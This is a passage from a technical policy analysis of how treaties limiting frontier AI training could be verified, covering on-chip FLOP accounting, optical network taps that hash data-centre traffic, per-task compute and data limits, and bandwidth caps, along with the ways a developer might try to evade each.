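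Each list entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, which is enough for counts up to about 8 × 10^28. A list of a million chips takes up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips typically exchange. Data from outside the cluster gets its own entry, with its size and hash, because a developer could otherwise bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as training data.

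The sum is an upper limit on the compute behind a result, because it includes everything a chip has done since it restarted, even unrelated work. But it can miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic data, which Casper and colleagues would count towards a model's total. At the end of a run, the processors could combine their receipts into a single signed claim, for example that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP, without revealing the exact number.

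The method adds up the counts correctly, but it assumes that each guarantee processor can count its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's performance counters, scanning the code it runs, or estimating from power use. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but they are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. Power readings are harder to falsify, but the tests on two V100 chips showed how inexact they can be.

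A guarantee processor could also recompute a random part of each result. To check the work of one of the 192 parallel units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, it would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. Recomputing would be a strong check on whether the chip did what the developer declared, but the guarantee processor would have to be faster and more complex, which would make it harder to audit.

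Rival states would have to trust the guarantee processor much as they would have to trust a TEE, although a small, open design gives them a better chance of checking it. Petrie and Aarne suggest several precautions:

- Inspectors could pick finished processors at random and compare scans of them with the published design.
- The parties could use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A saboteur at the factory would not know what the chip was going to do.
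- Three manufacturers could each supply a processor, and the device would act on the majority result.
- Each party that monitors production could publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that no one has to rely on a single vendor's list.

The enclosure is harder because it has to keep probes out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. A verifier interested only in past use can use a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows an inspector that someone has opened it. Enforcing limits on future use requires an enclosure that detects a break-in and disables the chip at once. A large enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design, but the more chips it holds, the sooner a failed part will force someone to open it. Petrie and Aarne believe that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Under Petrie and Aarne's encryption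 scheme, a single compromised device could also forge messages from the devices that send data to it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building flexHEG into all leading AI chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Adding it to existing servers, for example by replacing the network card, would be faster, and they hoped this would be ready at large scale by 2027. That looks unlikely, because in April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip FLOP metering among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes.

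Cost may matter less than time. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast link to other chips would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be acceptable in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulation requires it, and 20 per cent with high-level backing.

### Hashing traffic at the boundary

Network taps need no changes to the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the data and must produce it if the verifier later asks about a particular hash.

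Each side suspects the other's electronics. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that both sides could trust and, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The gateway therefore relies on optical splitters and contains no processor that both parties have to trust. A splitter is a piece of fused glass fibre that sends the same light down two paths. It has no electronics, and either party can examine it under a microscope. With splitters in the right places, each party can see exactly what the other's devices send.

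Hashing alone would leave a gap, because the hashes cover the contents of each packet of data but not its header, which contains the addressing information. A sender can choose some header fields freely and could hide a message in them. Someone who chose between two port numbers for each connection, at 1,000 connections a second, could transfer about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway removes this freedom before traffic passes through. For an outgoing packet, the process runs as follows:

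1. In advance, each party's random-number device commits to a list of numbers. Both then reveal their lists, and the gateway combines them. Neither party can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's numbers.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites the free header fields with these shared random numbers. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right connection.
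3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a message.
4. The verifier's hash processor computes one hash over the contents of a fixed number of packets.
5. The hashes leave on a separate fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy, and the prover recomputes them from its own data to confirm that the processor is sending nothing else.
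6. A device controlled by the prover re-sends the hashes at regular intervals, in case the hash processor was signalling through their timing. Another splitter returns the re-sent hashes to the verifier's processor, which checks that the prover hasn't changed them.

Fixed or predictable values in the headers would be simpler than shared random numbers, but they would make it easier for outsiders to hijack connections.

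Hashes protect the prover's secrets only if the verifier can't guess the data behind them. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary, typically about 200,000, and find the one that matches. A specialised chip can compute about 5 × 10^20 hashes a month, enough to try every possible sequence of three tokens. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a text, the chip could try every plausible sequence of six. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending tokens to users in groups of at least ten, or covering about 100 packets with each hash.

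Their storage estimate is for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. It assumes the least efficient format, in which every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | 40 gigabytes per second |
| Data the prover stores in a year | 1,260 petabytes |
| Price of the disks for that data | about €22.5 million |
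| Hashes the verifier stores in a year, one per packet | 200 petabytes |
| The same, with one hash per 100 packets | 2 petabytes |

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the storage would cost less than 1 per cent as much as such a data centre. The estimate covers only the disks, not the servers and electricity needed to run them, but compression and a more efficient format could reduce the volume of data by several orders of magnitude. Incoming prompts add little data by comparison.

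The hashing also looks affordable. An FPGA that costs about $4,000 could hash about 410 gigabits a second using about an eighth of its circuits, and this cluster needs 320 gigabits (40 gigabytes) a second. The warden, however, handled only 39 megabits a second in a software simulation, about 8,000 times too slow for this cluster. Other researchers have built a warden from a programmable network switch that works at 100 gigabits a second. For a treaty, Cankaya would prefer circuits fixed in an FPGA, but no one has built that version.

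Stock exchanges provide a partial precedent. Deutsche Börse uses 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network, where regulators require complete records. The precedent is only partial because traders, although they may try to hide what they are doing, don't own the building or have an intelligence service behind them. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested their design in hardware. They expect most of the cost of a demonstration device to be a few months' work by a small team of engineers, with comparatively little spent on parts.

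### The capture phase and the manifest

Cankaya's MIRI paper includes such taps in a complete verification system. The boundary can be much smaller than a data centre. For inference, it can enclose a few hundred chips, which keeps the heaviest chip-to-chip traffic inside it. For training, it may have to enclose the whole cluster, unless engineers can tap the much faster links between chips. Cankaya wants the tap's functions fixed in hardware, because a device that cannot load new software gives an attacker very little to exploit.

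The capture phase runs all the time and treats every request alike:

1. A user's request enters through the tapped link, the chips process it, and the answer leaves by the same link. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the link, such as file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap hashes groups of packets without interpreting them, so it has no information about where one answer ends and the next begins. It sends no timestamps either, because their last digits could hide information.
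3. The hashes leave through the splitters and timing controls described above. Each party stores them and notes when they arrived.
4. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic.
5. The prover keeps the plaintext, or whatever it needs to reproduce the plaintext exactly, and writes a manifest.

The manifest lists what each stretch of hashes contains. Without one, the verifier would have only a long series of hashes, any of which could begin or end partway through a file or answer. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with one hash for every 150 packets and one token in each packet. If the model gives a 120-token answer and then a 70-token answer, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. A verifier who asks about the first hash needs both prompts and both answers, and the prover uses the manifest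 to find them.

Cankaya suggests a public and a private version. The public version would give the verifier only broad labels, for example that one range of hashes corresponds to an answer to a prompt and another to a file download. The private version would include the tokens and other details of the computation, and would stay at the prover's site. The verifier doesn't have to believe either version, because when it picks a range of hashes for replay, equipment at the site also checks whether the recorded data matches the label.

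The prover could attach a FLOP budget to the same entries, giving the model, the number of tokens, the context lengths and the resulting FLOP for each stretch of traffic. This would make some false budgets much harder to defend. The operator in the earlier example served short prompts but declared long contexts. With taps in place, that operator would need recorded prompts of the declared length, or would have to claim that the extra text was already inside the boundary.

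### Traffic records, FLOP and physical security

A hash commits the prover to the data that crossed the cluster's boundary, but it doesn't show how many operations produced that data. Suppose a cluster finishes training a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each. The file would be 200 gigabytes and could leave over a 40-gigabyte-per-second connection in five seconds, whether the training took 10^24 FLOP or 10^25. A cluster could also run a secret workload for a week without changing any hash, as long as the results stayed inside.

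Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit and aim to stop the prover from getting the results of secret work out unnoticed. To estimate FLOP, the verifier has to combine the traffic records with replay and a comparison of declared work and capacity. Memory checks can provide further evidence of what the chips held.

Even recorded traffic can contain hidden data. A language model often has several acceptable choices for the next token, and small numerical differences between chips make it hard to prove which one it should have chosen. A prover who controlled those choices could encode information in ordinary-looking answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover could still hide about 0.1 bits per token even if the verifier replayed the work with the best statistical methods. At full output, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte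 model in less than three days. That is a worst case, and reproducing every answer exactly during replay would remove most of the problem.

The taps are also useless if data can leave by another route, so the scheme depends on guards and inspections. Cankaya sorts the site's equipment and activities by how closely the parties have to watch them:

- Continuous monitoring covers the people who enter the data centre, the devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. The verifier's sensors can raise an alarm but send the verifier nothing else.
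- Occasional random inspections cover the optical parts, the sensors, any seals, and the origin of each device. The splitters should be easy to swap, so that an inspector can take one to a laboratory without warning and cut it open.
- Each party treats chips made outside its own country as untrustworthy, however often it inspects them. The same goes for foreign software, unless a mathematical proof shows that it works as specified.

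Shielding, filters and jamming can reduce leakage outside the tapped links, but they can't bring it to zero.

If a prover switched off the taps, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. To avoid detection, the prover would have to make the verifier's equipment produce convincing false hashes, which it could practise in private on a replica of the system. Cankaya expects such an attacker to target the supply chain, the construction work or the installed hardware. The prover also worries that the verifier's inspectors could be spies, so it may insist on mixed teams whose members watch one another.

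Cankaya requires that the parties be able to install the system within weeks or months and that it cost less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. These are targets, and the estimates behind them are incomplete. An earlier cost estimate for the taps holds only if total traffic is no more than about 100 times user traffic, and Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic at AI data centres as an open question.

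## Dividing the work into pieces with fixed limits

Traffic records establish what entered and left a cluster, but a verifier who sees only hashes can't tell whether the chips were serving customers or training a new model. Reading the code would expose the prover's secrets and might still not reveal training, because a determined prover could disguise training code as something else. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can correctly sort every possible program by its behaviour.

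In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), Daniel Reuter and colleagues propose an external test based on how much data enters and leaves each part of the work and how much computing happens in between. The test is meant to let a data centre show that it did no frontier training, while still running inference and keeping confidential information private.

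### The definition

Before the period in question, the prover commits to a frozen package, F, which contains the model's weights and the code that runs it. The recorded traffic is then a series of inputs and outputs. The workload is compartmentalized if the prover can divide this traffic into pairs, each with an input x and an output y, so that every pair meets three conditions:

size of x ≤ I

size of y ≤ O

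FLOP needed to compute y from F and x ≤ K

The parties agree on the limits I, O and K in advance. The third condition requires y to follow from F and x alone. If an operator secretly trained a better model on the chips last week and used it to write today's answers, F and x will not reproduce those answers.

The earlier example, a dense model with 80 layers and 100 billion parameters, gives an idea of reasonable limits. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token takes 18 bits, so a million tokens take 2.25 megabytes. Reading a million tokens and writing another 100,000 takes about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP, of which attention accounts for nine tenths. A verifier might therefore allow 3 megabytes of input, 300 kilobytes of output and 3 × 10^18 FLOP per piece. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is more than three million times that compute limit.

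### Why inference fits and frontier training does not

Both kinds of work build up a large internal state. During inference, a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In the example model, this cache takes about 3.3 megabytes per token, or 3.3 terabytes for a million tokens, although many newer models compress it heavily. A computer can reproduce an answer without a copy of the cache, because it can rebuild the cache from the text and the frozen weights within the compute limit.

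The state of a training run consists of the current weights and the optimizer state, which is the running averages that help determine the next change to each weight. This state can be recomputed from a small starting point and the training data, but only by repeating the run. A prover who wants to disguise training as a series of small pieces must therefore either rebuild the state or carry it from one piece to the next.

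In an online discussion, one of the paper's co-authors gave rough figures for both options. A normal inference output based on a million tokens needs about 2 megabytes of input. A single piece covering a training run on a trillion tokens, which the co-author describes as 30 to 100 times smaller than modern pretraining, would need about a million times as much input and compute. The prover could instead make each training step its own piece, with no more text than an ordinary request. But each step also needs the state left by the previous step. For Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the co-author estimates that state at 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times the size of the step's text.

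The example model, which is smaller, gives similar results. The table assumes ten bytes of training state per parameter and short training texts.

| Attempted piece | Input besides F | Output | Compute (FLOP) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a million tokens | 2.25 megabytes | Up to 300 kilobytes | 2.2 × 10^18 | Yes |
| Whole training run on a trillion tokens | About 2 terabytes | 200-gigabyte model | 6 × 10^23 | No, it breaks all three |
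| One training step on a million tokens | About 1 terabyte | About 1 terabyte | 6 × 10^17 | No, it breaks both size limits |

In the second row, the compute is about 200,000 times the limit rather than a million times, because the limit has to allow for the attention computation that long prompts require. The margin is still very wide. The third row shows that a compute limit alone would be useless, since a training step can use less compute than a long request.

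Reuter and colleagues argue that inference has this property naturally and that frontier training necessarily lacks it. The figures show that today's training methods miss the limits by a factor of hundreds of thousands or more, but not that every possible method must. The co-author acknowledges that a prover could shrink the training state, but compressing Kimi K3's state a hundredfold would still leave it at least 50,000 times too large. The argument fails only if someone finds a way to train a frontier model while passing no more than a few megabytes between steps.

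### How a verifier can check the limits

The paper's protocols are called proofs of compartmentalization. A check built on the definition, using the gateway records and a server for replay, could run as follows:

1. The prover commits to F.
2. The gateway hashes everything that crosses the monitored boundary while the chips work.
3. The prover divides the record into pairs of inputs and outputs and commits to the division.
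4. The verifier checks the size of every pair against the number of packets its hashes cover.
5. The verifier picks some pairs at random.
6. For each of these, a replay server loads F and the recorded input, and computes the output.
7. The verifier compares hashes of the server's input and output with the hashes on record, and checks that the server finished within the time allowed.

The prover can own and control the replay server, because the verifier checks only its inputs, outputs and running time. This removes the main danger of replay on the verifier's own equipment, that the prover's secrets could leak. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of their gateway's replay protocol to others, but they point to a similar arrangement, in which the prover replays the chosen computations in a facility that attests to its work and controls what information leaves.

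The verifier limits the time allowed instead of counting operations. If the server has 64 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, it needs 47 seconds for 3 × 10^18 operations at full speed, and about two and a half minutes at a more realistic 30 per cent of that speed. If the verifier allows the longer time, a cheat who runs the chips at full speed can perform 10^19 operations, about three times the intended limit. Uncertainty about utilization made the machine-based FLOP count hard to use near a legal threshold, but it hardly matters when honest and forbidden work differ by a factor of 200,000.

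The prover should have as little freedom as possible in dividing the traffic, because a prover who chooses the division after the traffic is recorded can search for one that makes suspicious traffic look harmless. The parties could fix the division in advance, for example by time of day, or agree on a rule that splits the record at certain markers.

Random checks limit how much unexplained data can leave the site. If the verifier replays one pair in a thousand, the prover can expect to send out about a thousand false pairs before one is caught. At 300 kilobytes each, those could carry 300 megabytes, while getting the example model out would take about 670,000 pairs. Random checks don't limit the compute used to produce a false pair, because the verifier measures compute only for the pairs it replays. To determine how much secret work the chips could have done, the verifier must also account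 for their idle capacity.

The check assumes that the gateway captures all the traffic, that no data already inside the boundary, apart from F, helps to produce an output, and that replay gives exactly the recorded output. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers reports that Cankaya reproduced inference outputs exactly by recording how the developer had arranged its hardware and software, and that the auditor doesn't need identical hardware.

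How much the check covers also depends on where the parties draw the boundary. If it surrounds a whole data centre, the taps can catch only the results of a secret training run. If it surrounds a single rack, a run that uses many racks has to send its updates through the taps as well. Drawing the boundary around each rack makes the check much stronger, but it requires more taps, and honest inference has to fit within one rack.

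### Loosening one limit at a time

If the verifier dropped the input limit and kept the other two, a prover could spread a training run across many pieces, each with few operations and a small output. Each piece would load everything that earlier pieces had sent out, use it to update the frozen model, train for one step and send out a small correction. This would work because a large enough input can carry the results of a lot of earlier computing into a piece with a low operation count. Petrie and colleagues describe a related problem, which they leave open for their own hardware scheme, in which a prover smuggles in extra compute through inputs that are supposedly training data.

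Without the output limit, a piece could take in a few megabytes of text and send out a gradient, the list of changes to the weights computed from that text. For the example model, a gradient is about 200 gigabytes, too large for the next piece to take in. Hidden chips outside the boundary could still collect thousands of gradients and add them up, which takes far less computing than producing them. But they couldn't send the improved weights back, so the next gradients would come from the old model. Ordinary training needs many steps in sequence, and the prover would get only one for each version of F. The output limit therefore seems to matter more for stopping the cluster from helping a site elsewhere or sending out a finished model than for stopping training inside the cluster.

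Without a limit on compute, a prover could fit an entire training run inside one piece and still stay within the limits on input and output size. The input would be a short program that has the model generate its own problems, attempt them and learn from the scores, much as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. After months of training, the prover could use the improved model to answer a few questions within the same piece and send out only the answers. Replaying the piece would also take months, so a verifier could hardly check it.

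With all three limits in place, one piece can pass to another only as much learning as fits within the input limit. The prover can spread work over millions of pieces, but each starts again from F with at most 3 megabytes of new data.

This protection depends on how often F may change. A prover who could replace the frozen package after every training step could get around the input limit, so new versions need to be rare or approved by the verifier.

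### Why a total says little about compliance

In the system overview for MIRI, Cankaya argues that aggregate totals such as training FLOP are weak evidence of whether the prover complied with an agreement. The rules he wants to verify are about the kind of work: whether chips did inference or training, whether they ran only approved models, and whether anyone used those models for prohibited purposes. His system therefore collects evidence that can identify each forward pass.

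A cluster of 100,000 chips running at 35 per cent of capacity performs about 9 × 10^25 operations in a month. The total would be the same whether the cluster was answering customers' questions, training a model almost up to the 10^26 threshold, or serving a model that the agreement bans.

Limits on each piece separate the first case from the second, even if the prover overstates or understates the total. They don't identify the third. A banned model's answers are just as small and take just as little compute as any other model's, and they follow from F if F is the banned model. The verifier would also have to compare the hash of F with a list of approved models. Even this check doesn't detect harmful uses, because instructions for making a weapon take up no more space than harmless instructions.

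For such questions, a person or a machine has to examine the content. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of his paper, Cankaya proposes that the prover enter a random part of the stored evidence into a secure evaluation environment, similar to the jointly secured cluster that Baker and colleagues suggest. Petrie and colleagues note that such automatic checks require a technically precise claim. Where the claim can't be made precise enough, they suggest letting the verifier's representative examine the records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. The claim "this was not frontier training" is too vague for a machine to check, and compartmentalization replaces it with three numbers.

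The objection to totals therefore holds for bans on certain kinds of work, but is weaker for rules that set thresholds in FLOP. The EU and California allow training above their thresholds and attach duties to it. A lawful training run would break the limits on each piece, like a forbidden one, so the prover would have to run it on separate, declared chips, where the verifier would still have to count operations. Piece limits suit an agreement that prohibits or pauses frontier training while letting inference continue, but they are little help to a regulator who needs to know whether a model took 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train.

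Other methods are also designed to tell training from inference without reading the code. MIRI describes a classifier by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that recognises training from signals such as a chip's memory use and power consumption, and a way to build classifiers for disguised training. The classifier adds no work for the chips, but many of these signals come from the chips, and a prover who owns them could falsify the readings or schedule its training to imitate inference. A size limit is harder to get around this way because the verifier measures traffic that has crossed the boundary.

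### Long agent sessions

An AI agent may work on a task for hours, calling tools, reading the results and calling the model again. This is inference, which Reuter and colleagues want to leave undisturbed, but the limits must be set carefully.

If a session that takes in 50 million tokens is treated as one piece, that piece needs more than 100 megabytes of input, many times the limit. If each call is its own piece instead, no piece contains more than the model can read at once, however long the session lasts. The agent's software then has to send the full context across the boundary with every call, as many programs that use language models already do.

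The compute limit for a piece should count the operations needed to reproduce it from the beginning, while the declared budget should count the operations the chips performed. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, each of which adds 5,000 tokens, until the context reaches a million tokens. With a cache, the example model performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations in the whole session. A replay server has no cache and must process the entire context again for each call it checks. Replaying all 200 calls would take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, or 70 times as many. The verifier replays only a few calls, so the extra computation is manageable. But if a prover declared the sum of its pieces' compute limits as its budget, that budget would be at least 70 times too large.

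The agent's tools are a further complication. If it edits files on a computer inside the boundary, those files help determine its next answer, and a large software project can exceed 3 megabytes. Putting that computer outside the boundary would solve the problem, because everything the model reads would then arrive as recorded input.

Video is harder to allow because an hour of it at 5 megabits a second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, a thousand times as much as a million tokens of text. If the verifier raises the input limit to fit that, Kimi K3's training state is only about 4,000 to 9,000 times the limit, and a prover with good compression could start to bring it closer to the limit. A model that generates video needs a higher output limit too. Giving video models their own clusters and limits would be safer than loosening the limits for everyone.

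### Reinforcement learning made of many inference calls

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from attempts generated by ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes of inference verification would probably be ineffective for this reason and because reinforcement learning needs little communication. Developers could generate attempts with the 95 per cent of their compute that is under verification and use the other 5 per cent covertly.

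Every attempt in this scheme would pass the check, because each is a small output that follows from F and a short prompt. The hidden chips would compute the updates. Reuter and colleagues claim that a data centre could not pass their protocols while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to defeat them. Their claim applies to training inside the inspected data centre, but in this scheme the learning happens elsewhere.

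The limits still make this harder for the prover. For the next round, the prover has to load the improved model back into the monitored cluster, and 200 gigabytes of new weights won't fit into a 3-megabyte input. Without the new weights, the cluster keeps generating attempts from the old model, which become less useful as the hidden copy improves.

A prover might try to send a much smaller update with each prompt. If each attempt is scored only as a pass or a fail, 20 million attempts yield at most 20 million bits of new information, or 2.5 megabytes. The prover could send those scores and have the cluster rebuild the improved model from them, but repeating the training would exceed the compute limit. Sending a low-rank update, which describes a change to a large table of weights with two short lists of numbers, would take less compute. The simplest such update to the four main attention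 tables in each layer of the example model has about 6.6 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 13 megabytes, which is too much, but at two bits each they take up 1.6 megabytes and fit.

It is unclear whether such a crude update could produce frontier-level progress, and resolving this matters more for this scheme than refining the pretraining figures further. A verifier could prevent the trick by approving the code in F, so that the model can treat its input only as text. The prover would then have to reveal that code, or at least let a trusted environment examine it.

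### Training with little communication

Ordinary training sends enormous amounts of data between chips at every step. Low-communication methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model and combine the results only occasionally. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that these methods can make each site's compute and bandwidth look like those of non-AI work, which defeats any mechanism that searches for a single large concentration of compute.

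They also weaken simple limits on bandwidth. The groups that trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed to about 1/146 of their original size. For a trillion-parameter model, one update compressed this much would be about 27 gigabytes. If a verifier limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending the update would take about 46 minutes. At ten seconds per step, the 30 steps between updates would take five minutes, so the limit would slow training roughly tenfold. That may not deter a state. But nobody knows whether the method works as well with thousands of racks, since Covenant-72B used only about 20 groups.

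Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes making bandwidth limits more effective by dividing the chips into "pods" of restricted size and limiting each pod's traffic to what inference needs. A router would send each request to a random pod to prevent a prover from passing a training job along a fixed sequence of pods. The design would be cheaper to run because it requires no replay or traffic analysis. However, it limits only how fast data moves, so a prover could still move the data for a training job by taking longer.

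If the boundary runs around each rack, piece limits make a different demand on the same traffic, which is that each output must follow from F and a small input. A 27-gigabyte update would take up about 90,000 outputs of 300 kilobytes, and none of them would meet this demand, because each depends on what the rack has learned since it started. A verifier who replays one output in a thousand would expect to find about 90 false ones in a single exchange. Hiding the update in ordinary answers would be far too slow. At the 0.1 bits per token that Cankaya and colleagues consider possible in the worst case, a rack with 72 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would need about 176 days to send one update. The claim about adversarially designed algorithms covers this case, and the argument for it looks strong here.

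Honest inference can run into the same limits if it is spread over several sites. If the example model is split in half between two clusters, about 20 kilobytes must pass between them for each token, or 20 gigabytes for a million tokens. The verifier would have to draw one boundary around both clusters or require each to hold a complete model. *Beyond Training* expects several verification methods that work well on single clusters to be less effective for inference on scattered machines, and suggests governing the chips themselves in such cases.

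Limits on pieces of work cannot constrain chips that are outside every monitored boundary. According to MIRI, Rahman simulated distributed training on groups of chips too small to trigger monitoring requirements, and found that less than $4 billion of hardware could exceed 10^26 FLOP. The cost would be unattractive but not prohibitive for a developer with a strong reason to evade the rules. He proposes chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

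## Inputs loaded before the computation starts

The limits on each piece assume that everything a piece uses, apart from the frozen package F, crosses the monitored boundary as recorded input. In a working data centre, much of what a piece uses is already inside the boundary. Operators load a model's weights long before any requests arrive. They also keep caches of earlier conversations, store customers' documents for the model to search, and save the results of one job for use in the next. These are all staged inputs, and they make it harder to check how much data a piece used and how long the chips worked on it.

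### What the traffic records miss

When a user asks about a document she uploaded last week, the recorded request may be a single line of text. The answer also depends on the document, so a verifier who checks only the request against the input limit measures a small part of the real input.

A prover could use the same gap to disguise training as a series of ordinary requests. In normal training, the terabyte of training state that the 100-billion-parameter example model needs stays in the chips' memory between steps. Only the new text crosses the boundary, and it fits within the 3-megabyte limit. If the verifier replays such a step from F and the text alone, the result won't match. But the prover can claim that the output also depended on staged data, as it does for many honest requests.

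The traffic records also don't show when work on the data began. Suppose a request enters a rack at time t₁ and the answer leaves at t₂, but the data behind the answer arrived earlier, at t₀. The compute available for the answer is

n × R × (t₂ − t₀), not n × R × (t₂ − t₁).

A rack of 72 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, can perform 4.3 × 10^18 operations in the minute between a request and its answer. If the input document arrived a week before the request, the chips could already have performed 4.4 × 10^22 operations on it, about 10,000 times as many. Some of that work may be innocent, such as building a search index, but a declaration covering only that minute would omit all of it.

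### Counting staged data towards the piece that uses it

The definition of compartmentalization in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* implies a way to treat staged data. Since the output y must follow from F and the input x alone, any staged data s that y depends on has to count as input:

size of x + size of s ≤ I

This is far too strict for caches, because the example model's cache for a million tokens is about a million times the limit. But a replay server can rebuild a cache from the text. For each staged item, the prover could therefore list either the item itself or the data from which the server can rebuild it. Any rebuilding counts towards the piece's compute limit.

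| Staged data | Size of the item itself | Cost of rebuilding it | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document of 200,000 tokens | 450 kilobytes | Not needed | Yes |
| Cache for a million tokens | 3.3 terabytes | 2.25 megabytes of text and 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP | Yes, if rebuilt |
| Training state after a trillion tokens | About 1 terabyte | About 2 terabytes of text and 6 × 10^23 FLOP | No |

This also deals with the uncertain starting time, at least for the pieces the verifier replays. A prover who did a week of secret work must either list the result in full, which uses up the input limit, or show the computation, which exceeds the compute limit. A cheat can still bring up to 3 megabytes of secretly computed data into each piece, just as they can with data from outside.

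The prover has to commit to staged data before the verifier picks a piece to replay. Otherwise the prover could always invent an s that explains the output, such as a document instructing the model to repeat y word for word. Data that entered through a tap already has hashes timestamped on arrival. When data is created inside the boundary, the prover would have to add a commitment to its manifest.

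Document search needs one more adjustment, because the choice of passages depends on the whole collection. A collection of 10 terabytes contains about 4.4 billion passages of 1,000 tokens, and searching them all again for every sampled request would take a lot of compute. The verifier could instead count only the passages that the search returned and let the prover choose them freely. Picking five passages out of 4.4 billion conveys about 160 bits, or 20 bytes, so a dishonest choice would gain the prover almost nothing.

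### What may go into the frozen package

Anything in F is exempt from every piece's input limit, so F is the best place to hide the results of secret training. Committing to F by hashing it takes about four seconds for the example model's 200 gigabytes, at the speed of the $4,000 hashing device described earlier. But the hash only fixes the contents of F. If the prover has put secretly improved weights into F, every output will still follow from F and every replay will succeed.

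The list of approved models mentioned earlier can prevent this if it also covers inference code. To get on the list, new weights would need a known origin, such as a declared training run whose last recorded hash matches the hash of the weights. The verifier can compare the hashes without seeing the weights.

Frequent updates weaken the verification scheme even if each one looks harmless. In the reinforcement-learning scheme described earlier, each new version of F lets the hidden chips return improved weights to the monitored cluster. Weekly updates allow 52 rounds of learning a year, and daily updates allow 365.

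A commitment to F also doesn't show what else is in memory. A rack can hold the approved model next to a secret one and use the approved one whenever it has to send an answer. Memory wipes and bandwidth limits address this.

### Bandwidth limits in Plan A

Both methods are part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a road map rather than a prediction. For verification, the plan combines bandwidth limits and memory wipes with network taps, replay, and approved lists of weights and code.

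Two networks usually connect the racks in an AI data centre. The backend network carries gradients and other large objects between racks. The frontend network carries prompts, answers and, occasionally, a model's weights. Plan A would physically remove the backend network. Ordinary training depends heavily on that network, but inference could probably run without it if each request stayed within one rack.

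Removing the backend network would not be enough to prevent training. By one rough estimate, which could be far off, a rack can exchange about 4 terabytes a second over the backend network and 1 terabyte a second over the frontend, so training would slow by a factor of four at most. The parties would therefore also have to limit frontend traffic to a level that lets tokens through but not gradients. An online review of the plan discusses a limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack, assuming that an inference rack sends and receives only a few megabytes a second after compression.

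An update for a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte in an 8-bit format. At 10 megabytes a second, sending it takes

10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Ordinary training exchanges an update at every step. If a step takes ten seconds of computing, the limit makes training about 10,000 times slower.

The limit does much less to keep training data out. A rack training the example model at 40 per cent utilization processes about 48,000 tokens a second, or 108 kilobytes of text, which is around 1 per cent of the limit. At the full limit, the text for a trillion-token run could enter in under three days. The verifier is still protected because one rack would need about 11 years to perform 10^25 operations. A frontier run therefore needs many racks, which have to exchange training updates.

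SparseLoCo, the low-communication method used to train Covenant-72B, greatly reduces that exchange by sending compressed updates of about 27 gigabytes only once every 30 steps. This cuts the slowdown to the factor of ten calculated earlier.

A tighter limit would help, but bandwidth limits alone wouldn't slow SparseLoCo a thousandfold without also slowing honest services. The verifier would have to limit each rack to about 90 kilobytes a second. If each of the rack's 72 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, sending the answers alone takes about 320 kilobytes a second. A thousandfold slowdown is a reasonable target because the AI Futures Project hopes that hidden chips could amount to as little as 0.1 per cent of the world's compute. Slowing the monitored chips further would then matter little, because the hidden ones could do as much training.

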